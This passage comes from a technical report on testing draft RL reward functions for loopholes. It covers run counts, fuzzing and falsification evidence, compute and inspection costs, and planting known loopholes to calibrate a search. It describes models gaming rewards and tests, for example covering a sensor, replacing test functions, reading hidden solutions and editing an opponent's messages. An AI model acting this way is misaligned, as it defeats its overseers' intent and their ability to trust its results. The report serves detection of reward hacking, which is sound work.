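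Abdi and colleagues then tested whether training on Countdown damaged the model's earlier abilities, which they measured with HellaSwag. ES had nearly reached its best Countdown score by iteration 200. With further training, its HellaSwag score fell about 10% from its peak, while GRPO's stayed stable. After 500 iterations, the ES model's weights had moved about a thousand times as far as the GRPO model's. This part of the study covers one model, one training task and one test of earlier abilities.

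Hoy and colleagues switched off GRPO's KL penalty, so nothing held either method close to the starting model. They found a smaller ratio and attributed most of the ES movement to random drift. The two findings are compatible, because drift that leaves scores on the trained task unchanged can still harm something else.

Neither paper counts exploits, but forgetting complicates a loophole search with ES. If the measure of intent includes general usefulness, forgetting may lower it during a long ES run even when the reward is sound, and testers could mistake the drop for an exploit. To check, they can train a second ES policy for the same number of iterations on a reward they trust and see whether the same abilities decline.

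### Whether one algorithm is the better finder

No algorithm consistently finds the most exploits. In the study by Fu and colleagues, PPO exploited the reward on more models than A2C or GRPO did, but the order of A2C and GRPO varied between models. GRPO found the exploit in the reward for short answers and ES did not, but ES found a bug in Q\*bert worth nearly a million points. A3C's high rate may be due to the games it played.

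None of these comparisons was built to rank algorithms as searchers for loopholes.

| Comparison | Same task and reward for each algorithm | Equal training | What it measured | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues, Q\*bert | Yes | Yes | Game score | 3 |
| Booth and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Success at the task | 10 |
| Shihab and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Share of exploiting episodes | 10 |
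| Fu and colleagues | Yes | Not for Gemma2-2B | Reward and win rate during training | Not stated |
| Qiu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Average reward, with exploitation noted | 4 |

Small numbers of runs seriously limit these comparisons. With three runs of each algorithm, the clearest possible result is that all three runs of one exploit the reward and none of the other do. If the algorithms were equally good at finding the loophole, chance would still produce a split this extreme, in either direction, 10% of the time. With four runs of each, the figure is 3%. Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. If one algorithm has a *p* of 0.5 and the other 0.2, about 39 runs of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

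Even a large experiment of this kind would rank the algorithms for only one loophole and one starting policy. The stiff sensor cover and the exploit with exact parameters should favour different algorithms, and the results of Fu and colleagues suggest that the starting model can matter as much as the algorithm. Designers therefore have little basis for choosing the best algorithm in advance. They have more reason to include an algorithm they did not use to develop the reward, provided its runs are long enough and its settings good enough for it to learn the task.

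## Evidence from software fuzzing and control-system falsification

Two older fields have much better data on how often a randomised search succeeds. Fuzzing looks for inputs that crash a program, and falsification looks for inputs that make a simulated car, aircraft or other controlled machine break a formal requirement. In both fields, software can detect success automatically and each trial takes little compute, so researchers can repeat each search many times and publish the failures along with the successes.

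### Scoring a near miss

Falsifiers usually work with signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for quantities that change over time, such as speed or pressure. Each formula comes with a robustness score, which measures how far a simulation is from breaking the requirement. The score is positive if the requirement holds and negative if the simulation breaks it. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds:

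G[0,20](speed ≤ 120) has robustness 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds)

The search sets the throttle and brake. With full throttle at the first three of seven control points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds and the score is 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and the score is −0.2. A pass/fail result would not show that the first attempt came close to violating the requirement.

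Longer formulas combine such margins. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. An "if A then B" formula therefore scores highly whenever A is clearly false.

### Ten searches for each tool

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify such systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest falsification round. Each tool searched ten times for a violation of each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per search. The organisers also included purely random search.

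The round had 29 requirements with a fixed input format. For nine of them, every searcher that tried, including random search, broke the requirement in all ten searches. For eight others, one searcher broke the requirement every time and another never did. No searcher broke either of another two, and results for the remaining ten fell in between.

The table shows four requirements and six of the searchers. ARIsTEO builds a fast approximation of the simulator, ForeSee searches through the parts of the formula, and CRLFal uses reinforcement learning. GLLMPro gets inputs from GPT-5, and ConBO-LS fits a statistical model to earlier scores. Each entry gives the number of successful searches out of ten, with the average number of simulations those successful searches took in brackets.

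| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds if the engine turns slowly | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| Gap between the last two cars in a line keeps reopening | 10 (12) | 10 (11) | 0 | 10 (4) | 10 (1) | 10 (15) |
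| Levitating magnet settles near its target, version with the wider tolerance | 4 (358) | 1 (305) | 5 (809) | Not tried | 10 (170) | 0 |

If two equally good searchers ran ten searches each and succeeded ten times in total, one of them would have all ten successes only about once in 92,000 cases. Comparisons of learning algorithms with three or four runs each are much less able to distinguish skill from chance. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner, and random search did better than three of the specialised tools on the second requirement.

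The comparison isn't entirely even. ConBO-LS had a budget of 1,500 simulations for all the requirements for one machine, while CRLFal was limited to 100 per search. The teams also tuned their own tools. The ATheNA team, for example, reverse-engineered each model and wrote extra guidance for each requirement by hand. Designers who don't know what they are looking for can't expect such high success rates.

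The input format can matter as much as the tool. One requirement is that the gearbox must stay in first gear for a while after shifting into it. Random search found a violation in one of ten searches, after 923 simulations, when it used the freer of the competition's two input formats. With the fixed format, which holds the throttle and brake constant for several seconds at a time, it found a violation in all ten, after 21 simulations on average. The equivalent change for a reinforcement learner would be to hold each action for longer.

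Leaving out one tool can mean missing a loophole, as results for a steam condenser show. The condenser must keep its pressure within a narrow band for five seconds. In 2026, five searchers each tried ten times to break this requirement with the freer input format, and all failed. If those 50 searches had been independent trials of one method, they would have put its success rate below 6%. But according to the 2025 results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce, a tool called FReaK had broken the requirement in all ten searches, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, fits a simplified model of the machine and solves an optimisation problem to choose each new input (Khandait et al., 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025*).

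### Learners and language models as falsifiers

Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to measuring discovery probabilities for reinforcement learning. Their agent controls a car's throttle and brake, and at each step it receives the reward

exp(−robustness) − 1

which rises as the car gets closer to breaking the requirement. They compared two learning algorithms, A3C and DDQN, with two older search methods, simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method. Each method searched 20 times for a violation of each of nine formulas, with at most 200 simulated episodes per search. A search with A3C or DDQN is a short training run, so its success rate is a value of *p* for that algorithm and formula.

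| Method | Car never exceeds a speed limit | Gearbox stays in first gear for a second after shifting into it |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 65% | 75% |
| DDQN | 100% | 10% |
| Simulated annealing | 0% | 20% |
| Cross-entropy | 0% | 85% |

If these rates are accurate, reaching a 95% chance of breaking the gear requirement takes 29 runs with DDQN and three with A3C. Akazaki and colleagues note that DDQN tends to choose extreme throttle and brake settings, which don't break this requirement. They also suspect that learning helps less when all the quantities in a formula are discrete, like gears. They report each method at its best-performing time step, so a first attempt would probably do worse.

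The same rates can be used to compare plans for four searches.

| Plan | Chance of missing the speed violation | Chance of missing the gear violation |
|---|---|---|
| Four DDQN | 0% | 66% |
| Four cross-entropy | 100% | 0.05% |
| Two of each | 0% | 1.8% |
| Four A3C | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Mixing two specialised methods prevents the worst outcomes. Four searches with A3C do about as well, but nobody would know to choose A3C without already having these results.

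Later learners have also done well. In 2026, CRLFal broke 15 of the 16 gearbox and car-following requirements in all ten searches, and the remaining one in eight of the ten. Its reward at each step reflects how much the car's latest behaviour contributed to a violation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that the most successful tool of 2019 needed only one simulation on some problems, but this count excludes the training simulations, which a designer testing a reward would also have to run.

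Language models have a different advantage, because they can read the requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the formula, the names of the inputs and the results of earlier attempts. It ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 tools, and it broke six of them with its first simulation in every search. For the speed limit of 120, a smaller model needed an average of 25 simulations when it saw only numbered inputs and scores, but 1.4 when it also saw the names and the formula.

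GPT-5 mini also missed some violations. It broke a requirement on the levitating magnet in only one of ten searches, whereas random search broke it in all ten, after 39 simulations on average. GPT-5 mini was limited to 100 simulations and random search to 1,500, but random search's average of 39 suggests that the difference in limits explains little of the gap.

### The rising price of the next bug

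A fuzzer runs a program on randomly generated inputs and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers start from valid files and change them in random places. Coverage-guided fuzzers also keep any changed file that makes the program run code it hadn't run before, and make further changes to it.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how bug discovery grows with computing power, using more than 3,000 fuzzing campaigns on almost 300 programs. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it. If a hundredfold increase in machines finds five new bugs, they expect another hundredfold increase to find at most five more.

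Their explanation uses the same formula as the chance of finding a rare exploit. If bug *i* appears in a share p_i of inputs, the average number of different bugs that *n* inputs reveal is

Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Common bugs appear early, and those that remain are increasingly rare. Loopholes could follow the same pattern. Suppose a draft reward has five loopholes, that a single run learns them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, and that finding one doesn't stop the run from finding another.

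| Runs | Average number of loopholes found |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 4.5 |

Going from 5 runs to 10 finds 0.8 more loopholes on average, while going from 20 to 40 finds only 0.6 more and takes four times as many additional runs. Checking that a repair has stopped a common exploit takes far fewer runs than finding the next rare one.

Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of adding machines by recording single campaigns and dividing the times by the assumed speed-up, which ignores the time spent coordinating many machines. Campaigns on the program libxml2 started to reach new code faster again when they ran for months, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that a search has found everything it can.

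### What a clean campaign leaves open

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats a program's behaviours as species and applies Good and Turing's estimate for unseen species. It counts harmless behaviours as well as crashes, so a fuzzing campaign with no crashes still provides information.

In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images, and never crashed it. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the code had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate was about 0.8 in a million. A new kind of crash would count as a new species, so Böhme uses these figures as upper limits on the chance that the next input reveals one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the same interpretation.

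With no crashes in 124.8 million inputs, the rule of three gives a tighter limit: the chance that an input causes a crash is below 0.024 in a million, if the inputs are independent. The count of rare paths is more useful for deciding whether to continue fuzzing. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found an estimated 78% of the paths it could reach, and after 24 hours about 98%.

Testers of a draft reward could classify honest policies in the same way. Suppose 20 boiler-room runs are all clean, but eight of them end in a behaviour that no other run shows. The chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is about 40%, even though the exact upper bound on the exploit rate is 14%. It would be reasonable to continue the search, because it is still finding new behaviours.

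Böhme limits his claims to inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. The estimates also assume that the search doesn't change as it runs, which isn't true of coverage-guided fuzzers. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for coverage after 15 minutes was 71.7%. The true figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had suddenly reached a new part of the program.

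### Several fuzzers together

*EnFuzz* (2018) tested whether fuzzers work better in combination by running several different ones side by side on well-tested open-source projects and some commercial products. In 24 hours, the combination found 60 new vulnerabilities, while the best single fuzzer found 35.

The fuzzers also exchanged useful inputs during the search, so one could build on what another had found. Variety may therefore explain only part of the gain. Training runs normally share nothing, so mixing algorithms might help less. Designers could imitate the exchange by starting one algorithm's run from a policy that another has trained, if the two use the same kind of network.

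### Fuzzing the programs that grade language models

Fuzzing can also test a reward directly, without training anything. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) did this with graders for mathematics answers, code and tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program. Ray wrote a faulty and a strict version of each grader and gave both the same wrong answers, generated from templates. Over ten seeds, the faulty versions accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none.

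These percentages reflect faults that Ray built in deliberately, so his tests of existing tools are better evidence about real graders. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. Ray's rules require an answer to state the right number as its final result, but these ten only included it somewhere in the text. A narrower checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, while math-verify could read 90.

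A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. This result is no evidence that the tool catches faults, just as finding no loopholes is no evidence that a reward is sound if the learner never learned the task.

In 94 of 100 trials, a search through ready-made mathematics answers took at most two attempts to find one that a grader with a built-in fault wrongly accepted, and it never took more than four. A language model would probably need many more attempts, because it would first have to produce such an answer. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, fuzzing a grader measures the acceptance rate but not the production rate. Fuzzing can find flaws with little effort before training, but it can't show which of them a policy will learn to exploit.

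### Where the analogy breaks down

Böhme's fuzzer tried about 1,500 inputs per second. If a training run takes three hours, ten searches of 1,500 runs each would take about five years on one machine. A single fuzzing input or simulation is also more like one episode or answer within a training run, and a whole campaign is more like the run itself. A GRPO run of the length Lyu and colleagues used contains 76,800 answers. The 31 simulations CRLFal needed to break the speed limit therefore can't be used to estimate how many training runs a reward needs. Success rates across repeated searches are the closer comparison.

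The goals also differ. A falsifier searches for behavior that violates the formula, whereas a loophole lets a policy satisfy the formula and defeat its purpose. One gearbox requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. Revving the engine to 3,000 satisfies this automatically, so a falsifier avoids doing it, but a learner rewarded for satisfying the formula might do it. In the boiler room, a falsifier working on the draft formula would never report the covered sensor, because covering it doesn't violate the formula.

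A falsifier could report the exploit if the designers also had a formula for their intent, such as "every real bell leads to an inspection". They could then train an agent to score highly on the draft while violating the intent formula. Success would prove that the draft has a loophole, but the success rate would probably overstate how often ordinary training finds the exploit, because this agent would be rewarded for violating the intent. Without such a formula, people have to recognise the exploit themselves, and *d* may be well below 1.

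Automatic checks can be wrong too. The ARCH-COMP organisers replay the inputs each team submits, and they could not confirm some violations reported by the tool FalCAuN, which checks signals only at discrete points in time. Reward testers could do the same by saving the policy and episodes behind every reported exploit so that others can replay them.

Reinforcement learning also narrows its search more than a coverage-guided fuzzer does. The fuzzer keeps an input that reaches new code even if nothing crashes, whereas a learner mostly repeats what earned reward. One long training run is therefore less likely to find several different loopholes than a long fuzzing campaign is to find several different bugs. Falsifiers usually stop at the first violation, so their success rates don't show how many different violations exist.

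Some lessons don't depend on these differences. Repetition matters for any randomised search with *p* below 1, and the reinforcement learners in Akazaki and colleagues' experiments often had success rates between 65% and 95%. Returns diminish when some flaws are much rarer than others. Different search methods miss different flaws, which favours using several when nobody knows in advance which is best.

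The sizes of these effects don't transfer to searching for loopholes in a reward. Nobody has shown that each new loophole takes twice as many training runs as the last, or that a mix of learning algorithms finds 60 loopholes where the best single one finds 35. Böhme's figure of less than one in a million took more than a hundred million trials, and nobody could afford that many training runs.

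## What a search costs and how to spend the budget

Finding an exploit with 95% probability takes 29 runs if a tenth of runs would learn it, and 59 if a twentieth would. The compute needed for that many runs depends mainly on the size of the model. *Steering RL Training* trained its 4-billion-parameter model for about three hours per run on four H200 chips, or 12 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). Runs that also saved the model's internal activations took about 3.5 hours on five chips and cost around $60. Lyu and colleagues, who used a smaller model, averaged 4.8 hours per main run on a single cheaper card, and their whole study took 242 GPU-hours. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used 400 CPUs for ten hours, or 4,000 CPU-hours, for each Atari run with ES.

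Two larger studies show how quickly compute use rises. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used about 32,000 H100-hours for 324 runs in its main experiments, an average of 99 H100-hours per run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues compared training methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. Their first comparisons used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run, later ones used 16,000, and their longest run used 100,000.

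| Run | Hours per run | Hours for 29 runs | Hours for 59 runs | Approximate price of 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 4.8 | 139 | 283 | $410 |
| *Steering RL Training* | 12 | 348 | 708 | $4,900 |
| *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | 99 | 2,900 | 5,800 | $17,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, first comparisons | 4,000 | 116,000 | 236,000 | $2.2 million |
| Khatri and colleagues, later comparisons | 16,000 | 464,000 | 944,000 | $9 million |
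| Khatri and colleagues, longest run | 100,000 | 2.9 million | 5.9 million | $56 million |
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues, ES | 4,000 (CPU) | 116,000 (CPU) | 236,000 (CPU) | Not priced |

The prices use rental rates from November 2026. *GPU rental prices* (overfeed.news) lists a typical rate of $1.46 an hour for the workstation version of the card that Lyu and colleagues used. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the other hourly rates, which are $2.95 for an H100, $6.88 for an H200 and $9.52 for a B200. Khatri and colleagues used GB200 chips, so the B200 rate is only a stand-in.

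GPU rental prices change so fast that dollar figures soon go out of date. The $60 runs in *Steering RL Training* work out at $3.43 per H200-hour, about half the November rate, and the H200 rate rose by 14.7% in the last week of November. Advertised prices can also differ from what renters pay. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Planning in GPU-hours and converting to money at the end is therefore better.

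Sometimes designers know only how many arithmetic operations a run needs. The research group Epoch AI converts operations into money with the formula

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining, because in reinforcement learning the policy generates answers for much of the run, and generation uses the chip less efficiently. On an H800, a run of 10^21 operations would take about 1,400 hours at 20% utilisation and 5,600 hours at 5%.

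### Where repetition stops

Most teams can no longer afford to repeat a run many times once it takes somewhere between 100 and 4,000 GPU-hours. Over that range, the price of 59 runs rises from thousands of dollars to millions. Even well-funded researchers repeat large runs only a few times, if at all. Khatri and colleagues ran their main recipe three times to measure its variability, using 16,000 GPU-hours each time. Running it 29 times would have taken 464,000 GPU-hours, more than their entire study, which took a little over 400,000. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, a single run of a 14-billion-parameter model accounted for most of the 5,000 GPU-hours in one group of experiments.

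Khatri and colleagues also note that the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the compute for its pretraining. At that ratio, 29 repeats of the reinforcement learning run would use more compute than the pretraining did. A large company might pay for that once, but probably not after every repair to the reward.

Forecasting a policy's score can replace part of a long run, but it doesn't show how the policy will earn that score, which matters most here. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted its success rate up to 16,000 hours quite accurately. If the real score rises well above such a forecast, testers have a reason to look for an exploit. But this check could easily miss the covered sensor, since that exploit scores no more than the best honest policy.

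Designers should also budget enough time for every run to be clean. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, clean runs took 5.5 to 7 hours. Runs where a worthless answer took over lasted only 2.7 hours, because the policy's answers became very short. If all 59 runs were clean, they would take 325 to 413 hours in total, rather than the 283 hours estimated from the average run time.

### Adding the cost of inspection

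The full cost of a search is

total cost = rounds × (runs × training cost per run + inspection)

A round is one test of one draft, and every repair starts a new round. Three rounds cost about $10,200 if each includes 29 runs at $83 per run (12 H200-hours at the November rate) and $1,000 of inspection.

Inspection can cost more than training. If a tester earns $60 an hour and spends an hour on each run, inspection costs less than an $83 run but more than eight times as much as a $7 run like those of Lyu and colleagues. The relative cost of training and inspection affects how carefully testers should inspect each run. Suppose a fifth of runs produce an exploit, a quick inspection costs $20 and catches half of the exploits, and a thorough one costs $60 and catches 90%. The table shows the cost of a 95% chance of exposing the loophole.

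| Inspection | Runs needed | Total if a run costs $83 | Total if a run costs $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 29 | $2,987 | $783 |
| Thorough | 16 | $2,288 | $1,072 |

If training runs are expensive, inspecting each one thoroughly costs less than adding runs and inspecting them quickly, but it costs more if runs are cheap. This holds only if the quick inspection's misses are independent from run to run.

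A language model can do some of the inspection, but people still have to check its false alarms. *Steering RL Training* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag exploits in programs. It was 67% accurate on held-out answers but only about 50% accurate during training. It still caught around 85% to 95% of the exploits, so most of its errors were false alarms. If such a judge wrongly flagged half of 200 honest answers from a clean run, a person spending two minutes on each flagged answer would need more than three hours to check them, or almost 200 hours for 59 runs.

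Testers can save most of that time by checking 20 randomly chosen flagged answers per run. If a third of the flagged answers are real exploits, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include one. If only 5% are, the sample will include none 36% of the time. A sample this small is therefore enough to find an exploit that a policy uses often, but can't be relied on to find one that is still rare.

The judge's accuracy may have fallen partly because its verdicts affected the reward. In one run that ended in an exploit, the policy's answers became unusually long, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. Testers can remove this possible cause by keeping the judge's verdicts out of training.

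### When to stop and what a repair resets

If the designers run one seed at a time and stop at the first exploit they detect, a loophole that each run finds with probability *p* takes 1/*p* runs on average, or five runs for *p* = 0.2. If inspection catches the exploit only with probability *d*, the average rises to 1/(*p* × *d*).

Running seeds one after another saves compute but takes longer. With three-hour runs and *p* = 0.2, a one-at-a-time search takes an average of five runs and 15 hours to find the exploit. Running seeds in batches of five cuts the average time to 4.5 hours but raises the average number of runs to 7.4.

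Every repair restarts the count of clean runs. Suppose a draft has three loopholes with discovery probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 per run, and each appears only after the designers repair the previous one. Finding them takes about 2 + 5 + 10 = 17 runs, and a clean result on the final draft takes 29 more, for a total of 46. If the designers instead completed all 29 runs in each of the four rounds, they would need 116. However, a completed round may reveal several loopholes at once, and the count of those found helps the designers estimate how many types remain.

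Old runs are still useful for checking a repair. If the designers save full records of the episodes, they can calculate the new reward for every old exploit. This takes almost no compute and shows whether the repair blocks the known tricks. Finding out what a policy would learn next requires new training, which took Lyu and colleagues about 16 GPU-hours for their four patched runs, including rebuilding the starting policies.

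Repairing until a round finds no exploit also makes a lucky pass more likely. If a draft has *p* = 0.1, 29 runs all miss the exploit 4.7% of the time. If ten successive drafts each have a new loophole with *p* = 0.1, there is a 38% chance that at least one passes. Designers who expect up to five rounds can keep the overall chance below 5% by using 44 runs per round, which lowers the chance of a lucky pass to 1% per draft. They also can't restart the count after an exploit without repairing the draft, because that would amount to deleting the run that found it.

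Some repairs can be checked by proof, without any training runs. In Osei's gridworld, every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or still held by the robot. The increase in the sensor's count therefore equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalties. If the simulator allowed at most K penalties per episode, deliveries would fall short of that increase by at most K under any policy. The proof depends on the robot carrying only one piece of dirt at a time. Osei's experiments used a softer penalty that doesn't provide this guarantee.

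### Cheap tests first

Repairing the reward invalidates all earlier clean runs, so the most expensive runs should come last. Otherwise, the designers may pay for a full round before discovering a loophole that someone could have found in an afternoon of reading.

Reading the reward code takes only a person's time. An experienced reader could have spotted the replaceable test function in *Steering RL Training*, a mistake the researchers think others could easily make. But the code may be correct while the sensor or simulator is wrong, as in Q\*bert, where few readers would have predicted the blinking platforms.

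Designers can also write a few bad policies by hand and see how they score. Osei's test of two such policies on 20 layouts took 1,600 simulated steps, or 8% of the 20,000 steps in the first training run. Handwritten policies and fuzzing a grader with wrong answers from templates can both reveal only tricks that somebody has already thought of.

For a language model, the next step is to sample the starting policy and estimate the exposure of known worthless answers. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for each estimate, about 5% of the number in one training run. Their audits took about 12 hours on an L4, a small data-centre chip. In the audit, one candidate judge accepted so few worthless answers that no pattern would have earned more than 0.17 rewards per step, so they left it out of the study, which saved some training.

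That judge may still be exploitable in some other way. An audit that tries only one answer from each family can miss a similar answer that the judge accepts at a very different rate. Lyu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for a particular string could differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.

Best-of-*n* selection is another test that takes little compute. The designers sample *n* answers or episodes from the starting policy and examine the ones that score highest. In *Steering RL Training*, the untrained model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of samples. At that rate, 3,327 samples would contain at least one attempt 95% of the time, whereas a full run generated 51,200. The rate includes failed attempts, so finding a successful exploit would take more samples. When many honest answers also earn full marks, the designers need to examine a random selection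 of the top-scoring samples, or they may never look at the exploit.

Best-of-*n* misses exploits that the starting policy almost never completes, such as closing the stiff cover. Asking a language model to look for flaws can help find some of these. One prompt in *Steering RL Training* told the model that the question was part of a check for weaknesses in the training environment and asked it to exploit any it saw. A model can still miss flaws it doesn't understand, and exploiting a flaw when asked doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to the same exploit.

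Short training runs with varied configurations follow these screens. They can find exploits that develop gradually through learning, but they miss those that need more time, a larger network or a finer simulator. The few full-strength runs, with the largest model and longest training the designers intend to use, find some of these but are too few to find rare exploits.

### Measuring the search with planted loopholes

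A clean result means more if the same search has already found loopholes that the designers planted. Software engineers have used this idea since the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed error seeding. Someone adds S bugs to a program, and testers who don't know where they are search as usual. If they find s of the planted bugs and u natural ones, the estimated number of natural bugs is

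u × S / s

Suppose the boiler-room designers plant ten loopholes, and their search finds six of them along with three natural ones. That gives an estimated 3 × 10 / 6 = 5 natural loopholes, with two still to be found. The estimate is very rough because, with six out of ten found, the 95% interval for the share that the search finds runs from 26% to 88%, which would put the number of natural loopholes between about 3 and 11.

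If the search finds no natural loopholes, the formula gives zero however weak the search is, so the share of planted loopholes it finds is more useful. A search that finds all ten has, with 95% confidence, at least a 74% chance of finding another of the same kind. If the designers initially put the chance of one such loophole existing at 50%, and a search with a 74% chance of finding it found no natural loopholes, their estimate would fall to 21%.

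*Hack-Verifiable Environments* shows how to plant loopholes so that software can detect their use without anyone judging the model's behaviour. It gives language models a text game and a simulated file system, where it hides the solution, a faulty copy of the game's rules, or something similar. In one version of the Tower of Hanoi, the fault lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. The software records an exploit whenever the model reads the hidden file or uses the fault.

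The rates differed between types of loophole. On average, the 12 finished models used a faulty rule in 34.8% of sessions of three games. They read their opponent's private instructions in 17.5%, read a hidden solution in 12.7%, and edited text that their opponent would see in 3.8%. Seven of the models never edited that text, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.4% of sessions. Faulty rules also varied widely in how easy they were to find and use. A search that finds one planted loophole may therefore be poor at finding another, and planting ten copies of the same trick would be a poor test of how well a search finds loopholes in general.

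Designers can also vary the difficulty of a planted loophole. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the easiest setting gives the model the solution's location, and the hardest encrypts the file and puts the key in a different folder. The models used the harder loopholes less often. For the boiler room, the designers could make the sensor's cover stiffer and stiffer until the search stopped finding the exploit, which would show roughly how difficult a loophole the search can find.

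Planted flaws are probably easier to find than the natural ones that remain. People can plant only flaws they can imagine, and they have already tried to remove those from the draft. Researchers also choose planted flaws for convenience. *Steering RL Training* concentrated on the replaceable test function partly because the untrained model almost never used it, which made the effect of training easy to see. The alternatives were harder to score, because a model might have left out the test code to cheat or just by mistake. Natural loopholes can be ambiguous in the same way.

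Designers can narrow this gap by asking a separate team to plant the flaws, or by undoing repairs from earlier drafts. Undoing repairs brings back real mistakes, but mostly ones the search has already found. Flaws that other teams found in similar rewards would be a better test. Even with these measures, the share of planted loopholes that a search finds is best treated as an optimistic estimate of the share of natural ones it would find.

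The designers should plant each loophole in a separate copy of the draft. If one copy contains several, a run may exploit only the easiest and miss the rest. A loophole planted in the draft itself may hide a natural one, and runs on that altered draft wouldn't count towards a clean result. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* says that its method assumes a bug-free base environment and requires somebody to adapt each faulty rule to its game by hand.

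### A 60-run plan for the boiler room

The robot has a draft reward for answering the alarm, and its designers have finished the low-compute screens. They choose two settings to vary for each algorithm, which gives four configurations per algorithm and 12 in all. Each configuration gets four short runs with different seeds and one full-length run with the largest network.

| Algorithm | First setting | Second setting | Short runs | Full-length runs |
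|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | New action every step, or each action held for four steps | Random start, or start from an honest policy | 16 | 4 |
| SAC, version for discrete actions | Low or high temperature | Discount factor of 0.95 or 0.99 | 16 | 4 |
| ES | Small or large perturbations | With or without virtual batch normalisation | 16 | 4 |

Before starting the search, the designers train each configuration on their measure of intent. If a configuration can't learn the job, they lengthen the short runs or change the settings. They also write down the minimum draft score that a run must reach to count. Otherwise they could be tempted to discard runs after seeing what the policies do.

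The designers then test how well the search finds loopholes, using six copies of the draft, each with a different planted loophole. One short run of each algorithm on each copy adds 18 runs to the 60. Suppose these runs find every loophole except the stiff cover. The designers can then conclude with 95% confidence that this small search finds at least 42% of loopholes like these. A search with twelve configurations and several seeds each should find more. They could also run each of the nine remaining configurations once on the copy with the stiff cover, since ES with large perturbations may find it even if the others don't.

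The main search starts with the short runs, alternating between algorithms. The simulator compares each run's draft score with its record of bells and inspections. A tester then spends 15 minutes replaying ten episodes from the final policy and a few from saved checkpoints. If any run produces an exploit, the designers stop, repair the reward, rescore the old exploits and start again at run 1. If they find exploits in the third run of the first round and the eighth run of the second, and the third round is clean, the search takes 71 runs in total.

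For a small robot simulator, the testers' time would probably cost more than the computing. At an assumed $2 per short run and $10 per full-length run, one clean round and the 18 runs with planted loopholes would cost $252. Inspecting all 78 runs would take 19.5 hours and cost $1,170 at $60 an hour.

If all 60 runs are clean, the exact one-sided 95% bounds are as follows. They assume for now that the inspection catches every exploit.

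| Runs that the claim covers | Clean runs | Upper bound on the chance of an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | 60 | 4.9% |
| All short runs | 48 | 6.1% |
| All full-length runs | 12 | 22% |
| One algorithm, both lengths | 20 | 14% |
| One algorithm, full length only | 4 | 53% |
| One configuration, short runs only | 4 | 53% |

The bounds for groups apply to the average chance over the runs in each group. The fixed split between configurations doesn't weaken them, because for a given average, 60 clean runs are most likely when every configuration has the same *p*.

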